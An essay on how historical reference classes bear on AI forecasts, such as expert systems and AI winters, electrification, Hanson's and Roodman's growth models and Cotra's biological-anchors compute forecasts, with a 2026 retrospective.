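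Even the AI winter was mostly a loss of money and attention. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But chess programs kept improving steadily, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the middle of this period. An article in Communications of the ACM describes how AI research moved towards probabilistic methods in these years and how neural networks revived, often under the name of machine learning. Today's language models descend from that work. Someone who correctly forecast in 1990 that AI companies would struggle for a decade would have been wrong to conclude that machines would stop improving.

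A crash might do more damage to research now than it did then. Chess programs got faster in the 1990s because the computer industry was making faster chips, regardless of AI funding. The largest models now depend on companies spending huge sums on training runs, so progress would probably slow if investors withdrew. It seems unlikely to stop, since existing models and methods would remain, but this dependence on investment is a better argument for a slowdown than the number of past AI winters.

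### What carries over to current systems

Whether expert systems are a good precedent depends on whether their particular faults have come back.

| Feature | Expert systems | Current systems | Does the precedent hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Engineers interviewed experts and wrote rules | Models learn from vast amounts of text and other data | No |
| Scope | One narrow task each | One model handles many kinds of task | Mostly not |
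| Mistakes | Unreliable outside the rules, with little warning | Fewer fixed limits, but still confident errors | Partly |
| Finding the fault | Engineers could trace the chain of rules | Nobody can easily read the reason from a model's weights | Worse now |
| Hardware | Special workstations made in small numbers | Special chips from some of the world's richest companies | No |
| Place in the job | Often a small part of the work | Varies, and companies still struggle to fit it in | Partly |

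Where a system gets its knowledge matters most, because writing rules by hand was the largest cost of expert systems and the reason they stayed narrow. Senator describes language models as another way of capturing knowledge, which they get from the internet without anyone checking it first. Getting knowledge this way removes the bottleneck that limited XCON, so anyone who predicts a repeat of the 1980s has to name a different one.

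Senator cites a finding from MIT that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing, and a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. Both figures date from 2025 or earlier and measure adoption, not ability. They are consistent with the complaint that the technology is hard to fit into real work, as expert systems were, but they don't show that the models are about to stop improving.

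Far more money is going into AI now than went into expert systems. Senator estimates investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, against more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s recalls that the expert-systems business never grew very large. AI companies now have far more revenue than those vendors ever did, but that doesn't rule out a bust, since railway investors overpaid even though railways had plenty of passengers.

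Demonstrations are also less misleading than they used to be. SHRDLU, a program from 1971, answered questions in English about a table of coloured blocks, and a generation of students read its conversation with its creator, Terry Winograd. Winograd later said that the conversation was carefully scripted and that the program was never robust, even in its tiny world. Today anyone can type their own questions into a model, so the public finds its weak points quickly.

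### Failed predictions as a reference class

Another version of the argument uses past predictions, rather than past programs, as the reference class. Its proponents say that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI in about twenty years and have always been wrong, so today's forecasts are probably too early as well.

Muehlhauser checked this against the original sources and found that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973. Some of the most quoted predictions are also weaker evidence than they look. Herbert Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but he added that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the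 article was careless with details, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs. A collection of published forecasts includes only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolated from computing power and were apparently unrelated to expert systems. Hardly anyone in the 1980s boom was forecasting AGI, so the failure of expert systems is poor evidence about AGI forecasts.

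Not all early researchers were optimists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

The forecasts that people now count are also an unrepresentative sample. Of 65 individual forecasts in the collection, only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s and 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and forecasts that AI will arrive soon are more likely to get published.

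The survey also illustrates a more basic problem with counting failed forecasts. By 2022, the respondents who said 20 years or 20 to 50 years had been proved wrong, while those who said more than 50 had not. Until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proved too early but not too late, so the record of failed forecasts will be 100% over-optimistic whether AGI is one year away or a thousand.

The complaint that AI is "always twenty years away" has some basis. In a separate review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) judged by eye that the median forecast had moved back by about a year for every year that passed, staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suggests that people with no idea when something will happen choose that range because anything sooner seems unjustified and anything later seems overconfident. The statistician I. J. Good guessed 1978 in 1962 and about 1994 in 1970. Research on expert judgment,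 which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala drew on in a 2012 paper about AI predictions, also suggests that experts are likely to be bad at this kind of forecast.

Since 2020, forecasters' dates for advanced AI have moved closer, both on Metaculus and in surveys of AI researchers. If forecasters were only repeating the same comfortable number of years, their dates would have kept moving back. The shift could still be an overreaction to ChatGPT.

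The optimism of early AI researchers would help predict errors in today's forecasts if the same kind of people kept making the same mistake for the same reasons. That is why Flyvbjerg's corrections work for railways, where forecasts did not improve in seventy years. But people in AI noticed the mistake. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, worried that inflated expectations would bring another great disappointment, and Roger Schank told the 1984 panel about promising results in ten years and not delivering them. Later experts often erred the other way, like the Go enthusiast who in 1997 thought a computer champion might be a century away, and many recent forecasts have also been too slow. Adding twenty years to a modern forecast because of what Simon said in 1960 could correct for a bias that forecasters no longer have.

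The comparison with railways supports some suspicion of AI companies, because they raise money on their forecasts, as railway promoters did. But a correction like Flyvbjerg's needs a measured average error, and nobody has one for AGI forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old long-range forecasts were usually too vague to score and rarely came with probabilities. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program would count.

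The early sceptics who turned out to be right mostly argued from how the programs worked. Shannon doubted that conventional computers would ever be efficient at recognising patterns, and suggested building machines in which no single component had a simple function, which is a fair description of a neural network. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the 1960s in detail, and Muehlhauser found the criticism largely correct and impressive in hindsight. Muehlhauser guesses that after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to the optimists of the time, he might well have believed them, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon.

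## Arguing from electricity and the industrial revolution

People who expect AI to affect most of the economy tend to compare it with electricity or the industrial revolution. Electricity took about forty years to make American factories much more productive, so AI's economic effects may also come slowly. But the industrial revolution made the whole world economy grow faster, and AI might do the same.

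### Why electricity was slow

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it improves many kinds of work. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts steam power with better bread ovens, which help only bakers.

By the late 1980s, firms had bought many computers, yet productivity was growing slowly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, argued that electricity had gone through the same stage. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still provided around 80% of the power for American factory machinery at the turn of the century. Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and provided 78% of the power in 1929.

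Factories converted in stages:

1. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts and belts. Machines stood on several floors, close to the shafts, and all the shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were in use.
2. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor, or gave each group of machines its own motor. They kept most of the shafts and the old layout, so they saved some power and gained little else.
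3. Later they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others.

Most of the gain came from the new layout, which usually required a new building. David attributes much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway converted sooner. Productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s.

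Electrification was probably not the whole reason for the surge. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation, and their comparison with Britain separates what was typical of electrification from what was specific to the United States. The forty-year delay is therefore one country's experience with one technology, which makes it an analogy and not a base rate.

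### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing a method, turning it into products, and diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life. Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation in slides of the same name based on the essay. The AI examples below are Narayanan's, and the electrical ones mostly follow David's account of factories.

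| Stage | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models |
| Products | Motors and lamps | A code editor with AI built in |
| Early adoption | A factory swaps its steam engine for a motor | Individuals use AI to make simple apps |
| Adaptation | A factory rebuilds around many small motors | Software becomes extremely personalised |

Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better models mainly speed up the first. Adaptation may require new laws or a different division of responsibility within a firm. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the harm from the delay is well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that the parts of a job AI can do are often not the ones that slow it down, because earlier technology has already sped up the easy steps.

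Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a guide in September 2025 correcting the common misreading that they expect models to stop improving. They predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if models improve rapidly. They therefore thought it strange that interest in their essay rose after people found GPT-5 disappointing, and said that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their prediction either.

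This makes their position hard to test with laboratory results. The evidence has to come from use, and they distinguish making a tool available from people changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by AI standards, and the doctors' figures predate models that could reason well.

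Narayanan and Kapoor have since made more room for the possibility that self-improving AI would be an exception to their argument. In 2025 they held that the argument would survive even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because the obstacles lie outside the systems, but they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made the exception part of the main claim, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. Narayanan still doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

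*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is like past technologies. The objection is fair, since almost any technology would have modest effects in its first few years. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that they never put AI in a class of "normal" technologies, and only propose treating it as people treat other powerful general-purpose ones. But treating AI like electricity is still a choice of precedent, and the expectation of slow effects depends on it.

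Electrification also can't help predict when AGI will be built, because the forty-year delay David describes began after engineers had built working dynamos and motors. If AGI were built in 2030, electrification might suggest a productivity surge around 2070, but it gives no reason to expect AGI in 2030 rather than 2050.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) treats estimates of world output over the past two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, each far faster than the one before. Two equations fitted the estimates about equally well. One adds the modes together. Hanson preferred the other, which allows an old and a new mode to complement or replace each other, so a transition can be sudden or gradual.

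| Mode | Doubling time of world output, preferred fit | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| No clear interpretation, from 1730 | None | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 0.05 to 4 years |

To get the bottom row, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as a past one. In the preferred fit, farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of these ratios gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A third estimate, 2.1 weeks, comes from comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, though Hanson admits that brain growth is not obviously growth in output.

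The forecast of an economy that doubles every couple of weeks rests on two transitions, or three if brain growth is counted. Davidson's class of transformative technologies contained the same two events. The three speed-ups are very similar only in the preferred fit. In the simple sum, the last two were about 15-fold and 4-fold, so the next doubling time could be anything up to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson wrote in June 1998, gave a range of a month to four years.

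Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time either; it is the value that industrial growth eventually approaches in the preferred fit. In that fit, industry overtakes farming as the larger contributor in 2020, when world output should have been growing at about 5.5% a year, halfway between the two modes' rates. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

The predicted dates are even less reliable. If industry lasted through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the preferred fit puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson tested the method by predicting the next century's growth from data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred fit predicted 22-fold because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late. Hanson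 concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than timing. The later Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model* predicts a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles at least monthly, with the change taking less than five years.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* doesn't find a very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, though it still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. Two transitions seem too few to support a stronger conclusion.

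### Roodman's accelerating economy

David Roodman replaced the separate modes with one rule. In the 2020 model that Open Philanthropy published, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks along the way. The rate of growth is

g = s × y^B

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, so an economy ten times as large would tend to grow about 3.5 times as fast.

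Under this rule, output becomes infinite on a definite date. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next would take 13 and the one after that 9. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model has a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years.

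Roodman does not expect infinite output. Similar models have predicted infinities on dates that have passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to historical population and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and then halved. Hanson fitted the same kind of curve to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004.

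When Roodman fitted the model only to data before 1820, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990. A single smooth rule therefore doesn't capture the industrial revolution or the recent slowdown very well.

Standard growth theory gives the idea some support. If a generation doubles its workers, factories and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles technology, meaning how much a given set of workers and machines can produce, output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple everything, including technology, and get nine times the output. Growth accelerates because people can use an idea without using it up. Many economists avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much society spends on it.

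For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop weakened when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since a company can turn profits into more computers running more AI workers. Cold Takes notes that most growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over all research and all production. The argument then depends much more on whether AI will do all of that work than on the shape of the growth curve since 10,000 BCE.

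The ancient data deserve little weight. Before 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of output are mostly rough estimates of population. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* used this evidence to question the whole pattern of accelerating growth. Garfinkel thinks growth in each era was more likely irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed, than divided into Hanson's neat modes. In a comment on the piece, Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are behind us. Roodman still thinks the model should raise anyone's estimate of extreme outcomes, because even a small chance that it is right greatly widens the range of possible futures.

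### How the choice of history sets the answer

Electricity and computers left growth near its usual rate, so a forecaster who groups AI with them will predict similar growth, or even less. Kishtainy reports the economist Robert Gordon's doubts that newer inventions can match electric lighting and running water. Grouping AI with farming and industry leads to a forecast of explosive growth, because Hanson's class contains only the transitions that multiplied growth. A technology's effect on growth determines its class, just as people tend to call a period an AI boom if it ended in a bust.

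Steam belongs in both reference classes. It is the textbook general-purpose technology and the slowest entry on Davidson's list, but it was also part of the change that cut the doubling time of world output from about a century in 1750 to 15 to 20 years. Narayanan says AI could be transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, yet calls it normal technology. These claims are consistent if "normal" describes the speed of the change and "industrial revolution" its eventual size.

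A better starting point would be a list of all general-purpose technologies, compiled without regard to what happened to growth afterwards. The forecaster could then count how many preceded a lasting acceleration. The list would include farming, steam, electricity and computers, and the resulting chance that AI is followed by such an acceleration would be well above zero and well below one. But the forecaster would still be treating AI as an average member of the list, and no earlier technology on it could do the work of inventors, which is the feature of AI that most worries or excites people.

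### What the 2026 figures show

In official American figures from 2026, AI looks more like electrification than like a new growth mode. A quarter of businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years.

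A quarter of businesses were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, a faster uptake than that of electric power in factories. Electric motors can't have provided more than about a fifth of factories' power in 1900, some two decades after the first generating stations. But the two shares measure different things, because a firm counts as using AI even if it has changed only one task. That is closer to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than to rebuilding the factory.

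Total output grew faster than productivity. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) reports the government's revised estimate of annual growth, and attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. Investment is weak evidence of AI's usefulness, because building a data centre adds to measured output whether or not anybody later does more work with it. It is better evidence of investors' expectations, which were also high for railways.

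These figures are weaker evidence against Hanson than they seem. In one of his illustrations, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, when it becomes noticeable. Within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in two million years. In this scenario, productivity figures look ordinary in almost every year before the change. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict ordinary figures for 2026, so seeing them doesn't favor either view.

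Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate. AI companies' revenue and computing power might qualify, since both have been growing much faster than total output. But Hanson also points out that fast-growing processes almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. It would be stronger evidence if AI-run businesses kept their early growth rates after becoming a noticeable share of output, or if productivity jumped within a year or two in the firms that reorganised most thoroughly around AI.

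### Agents that do the adopting

A sufficiently general AI agent might redesign a factory, train its workers and persuade its owner, which electric motors could not do, so it could remove some of the delays that David described. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI workers as capable as people would spread very quickly, because they could read a company's messages and files within minutes, share skills with their copies, and spare employers the risk of a bad hire. Patel concludes that the models of 2025 spread slowly because they lacked abilities, and that people were using diffusion as an excuse.

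The argument is strongest for work already done on computers. An office can adopt AI without a new building, whereas owners of steam-powered factories often needed one to switch to electricity. New firms can also use AI from the start, as growing industries did with electric motors. The argument is weaker where the delay comes from a regulator, a professional body or a dispute about who is liable for mistakes. An agent can fill in an application for a medical licence, but it can't make the authority approve it sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages partly allow for this difference, since agents could shorten early adoption a lot and adaptation only a little.

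Patel's argument also implies that if human-like AI workers would diffuse quickly, the timing of their economic effects depends mostly on when AI becomes that capable, and the history of electricity is no basis for predicting that.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, combines parts of both readings. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than Daniel Kokotajlo does, mainly because Erdil sees too little evidence that AI systems could keep making AI research more productive with a fixed stock of chips and data. Even so, Erdil expects robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed within a year.

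Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the historical case for this longer timeline more clearly in a 2025 interview with Patel. Besiroglu compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more power, but farming, transport, finance and law also changed, and growth depended on all of these changes. On this view, AI can bring explosive growth, as Hanson and Roodman suggest, but only after many parts of the economy have changed together. More intelligence alone would be limited by shortages of other inputs, such as chips and experimental data.

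Another part of the case concerned abilities that evolved over a very long time, such as acting sensibly in an unfamiliar place. These have been harder for AI than abstract reasoning, which evolved more recently. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagreed about how much this matters. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about whether acting as an agent is much harder than specialised intelligence.

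Erdil's forecast has since moved fifteen years earlier, from 2055 (thirty years from 2025) to a median of 2040, though the two forecasts cover somewhat different events. The industrial revolution was the same precedent for both, so the shift presumably came from advances in what AI systems could do.

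## Arguing from the growth of computing power

Electricity and the industrial revolution are one case each, whereas engineers have recorded the speed and price of computers for most of a century. Many forecasts of AGI start from that record. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Measure how fast the compute used for AI is growing.
2. Choose an amount of compute that would be enough for AGI.
3. Work out when the growing supply will reach that amount.

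If the compute available today is C, the amount needed is A, and the supply multiplies by g every year, the wait in years is

log(A/C) ÷ log(g)

The growth rate comes from data, but nobody can measure A because nobody has built AGI. Davidson avoided this problem by using growth in compute only to count attempts at AGI. Most other forecasters have estimated A from the human brain, the only known example of human-level intelligence.

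### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. Programmers had written software that did some of the retina's work, such as detecting edges and motion, so Moravec knew roughly how much computing that took. He then scaled the figure up to the size of the whole brain. *Mind Children* (1988) gave the result as about 10^13 (ten trillion) calculations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers with human-level ability by 2010 and personal computers with it by 2030. About a decade later he raised the figure tenfold and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

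In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this around 2020, but didn't expect a machine to pass the Turing test until 2029, which left some years for the software to catch up.

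The simplest version of the argument can already be checked against Moravec's date for supercomputers. In 2008 the fastest supercomputer passed 10^15 calculations a second, a hundred times his 1988 figure, but no machine of the time had anything like human ability. Both men had estimated the compute needed to run a mind. A neural network also has to learn, which takes vastly more compute than running the trained network for a second or a day.

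### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to AGI, but defined by its effects. She measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic step. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

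It isn't obvious which biological quantity corresponds to training a model, so Cotra used several and called them anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain does while growing up as training. Cotra's middle estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP a second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She raised the median to 10^28 because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones and because 10^24 was only about ten times what the largest training runs already used. She was right not to take the raw count literally, since Google's PaLM model passed it in 2022, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and did not transform the world.

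The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that their average brainpower was that of a nematode, a tiny worm. This gives about 10^41 FLOP.

The neural network anchors got the most weight, and their calculation is longer:

1. Start with the brain's 10^15 FLOP a second, and raise it to 10^16 because the software of 2020 seemed less efficient than a brain.
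2. Work out how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network of that power would have. In existing networks each parameter accounts for between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP a second at human speed, which suggests about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. Estimate how much training data a network of that size needs. Studies of smaller networks suggest about 10^13 pieces.
4. Multiply by the "effective horizon", which is roughly how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

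With a horizon of one second, the total is 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. With a horizon of a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, it is 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Cotra's own medians are about ten times higher, probably because she combined ranges instead of single values. A model that handles customer service calls gets feedback within minutes or less, but someone planning a research programme may wait years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split these anchors into short, medium and long versions.

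Under the genome anchor, the model has the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
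| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The FLOP figures come from Epoch AI's visual guide to the report. Summaries differ on whether the short or the long horizon got 20%, but the two together got 35%.

Cotra then estimated when anyone could pay for this much compute. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, with limits on both trends. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, this gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the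 median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and thought that any median from 2040 to 2080 was plausible.

### From thirteen factors of ten to two decades

The highest anchor is 10^13 times the lowest, but if training compute grows fourfold a year, it would cover that gap in about 22 years, since each factor of ten takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(4), or about 1.7 years. Even the full range of the estimates, from 10^24 at the bottom of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the top of the evolution anchor, would take only about 46 years.

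Fourfold annual growth is a slightly cautious estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, training compute increases tenfold every 1.4 years.

The table starts from xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The middle column assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and methods never improve on those of 2020. The last column assumes the same growth in compute, but with methods becoming three times as efficient each year from 2020 onward.

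| Anchor | Year reached by compute alone | Year reached with better methods too |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2036 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2042 | 2032 |
| Evolution | 2049 | 2036 |

Choosing the medium horizon over the short one changes the date by at most four years, while ignoring improvements in methods changes the medium-horizon date by eight years. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they apply to the entire increase still needed, whereas an error in the amount needed is added only once.

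These dates are not forecasts, because growth on this scale would soon become unaffordable. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, so fourfold annual growth in compute requires spending about 2.7 times as much each year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $400 million, roughly what GPT-4.5 is thought to have cost in 2025, to $1 trillion within about eight years. Cotra's limit on spending therefore matters most for the higher anchors. Once developers reach that limit, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy gets larger.

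### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, whose first example is Moravec's forecast for 2010. He argued that brains and AI systems work by completely different mechanisms, so the amount of computing one needs is no guide to how much the other needs. In his view, what an AI system needs depends on how much its designers know, which nobody can estimate by studying neurons or nematodes.

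Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. In *Biological Anchors*, an explanation of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did because, if scaling up existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better method first.

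The usual reply is that human designs tend to fall short of natural ones by a fairly steady margin. Cotra estimated this margin by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A commenter defending her report under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) says that people tried this style of reasoning on a few cases with known answers and it "kinda sorta works". The commenter considers compute-based forecasting bad but better than the alternatives, and admits that the evidence for a steady margin is "very small and fragile" and rests mainly on an eight-page document. The commenter suggests strengthening it by, for example, deciding in advance what to measure, adding more cases, and checking whether the margin was the same for the machines of 1950 or 2000.

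Another commenter replied that a weak argument shouldn't move anyone much, even if it is the best available. Whatever year AGI arrives, people will produce weak arguments for many other years, so finding one for 2050 is little evidence for 2050. This seems right for someone who already has a reasonable forecast, but it is less convincing for someone with only a vague impression that AGI is far away, as most people had in 2020.

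David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific problem, which Alexander publicised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Most of the evidence came from comparing other technologies with natural counterparts such as kidneys and leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although machine learning methods improve enormously over such a period. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a factor of 300 amounts to about four years of growth.

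### The 2026 retrospective

In February 2026 Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the report had held up well. AI improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, much as Cotra expected, and her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. He thinks her main mistake was underestimating how fast methods improve. She had assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a threefold improvement each year.

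Cotra, and Davidson in a later model, expected effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the gap comes from methods improving faster than expected. Most of the rest comes from somewhat faster growth in compute itself, partly because companies ran training for longer, which Cotra's model did not include.

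Alexander estimates that AGI is about twelve factors of ten beyond the models of 2020. Closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, its AGI forecast moved from the early 2040s to about 2030.

The 30% came from a choice of reference class. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on those image tests, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model that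 didn't exist yet.

This sensible adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that methods improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching a 2012 image program was an easy task by 2019, while the leading language models were attempting hard ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any of the other three main ones. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that the estimate depended on one paper about image recognition and warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two such guesses.

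Alexander thinks the biological comparisons did less damage. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He can't tell whether the method worked or Cotra was lucky. He also thinks that the new approach Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, since existing methods improved so quickly.

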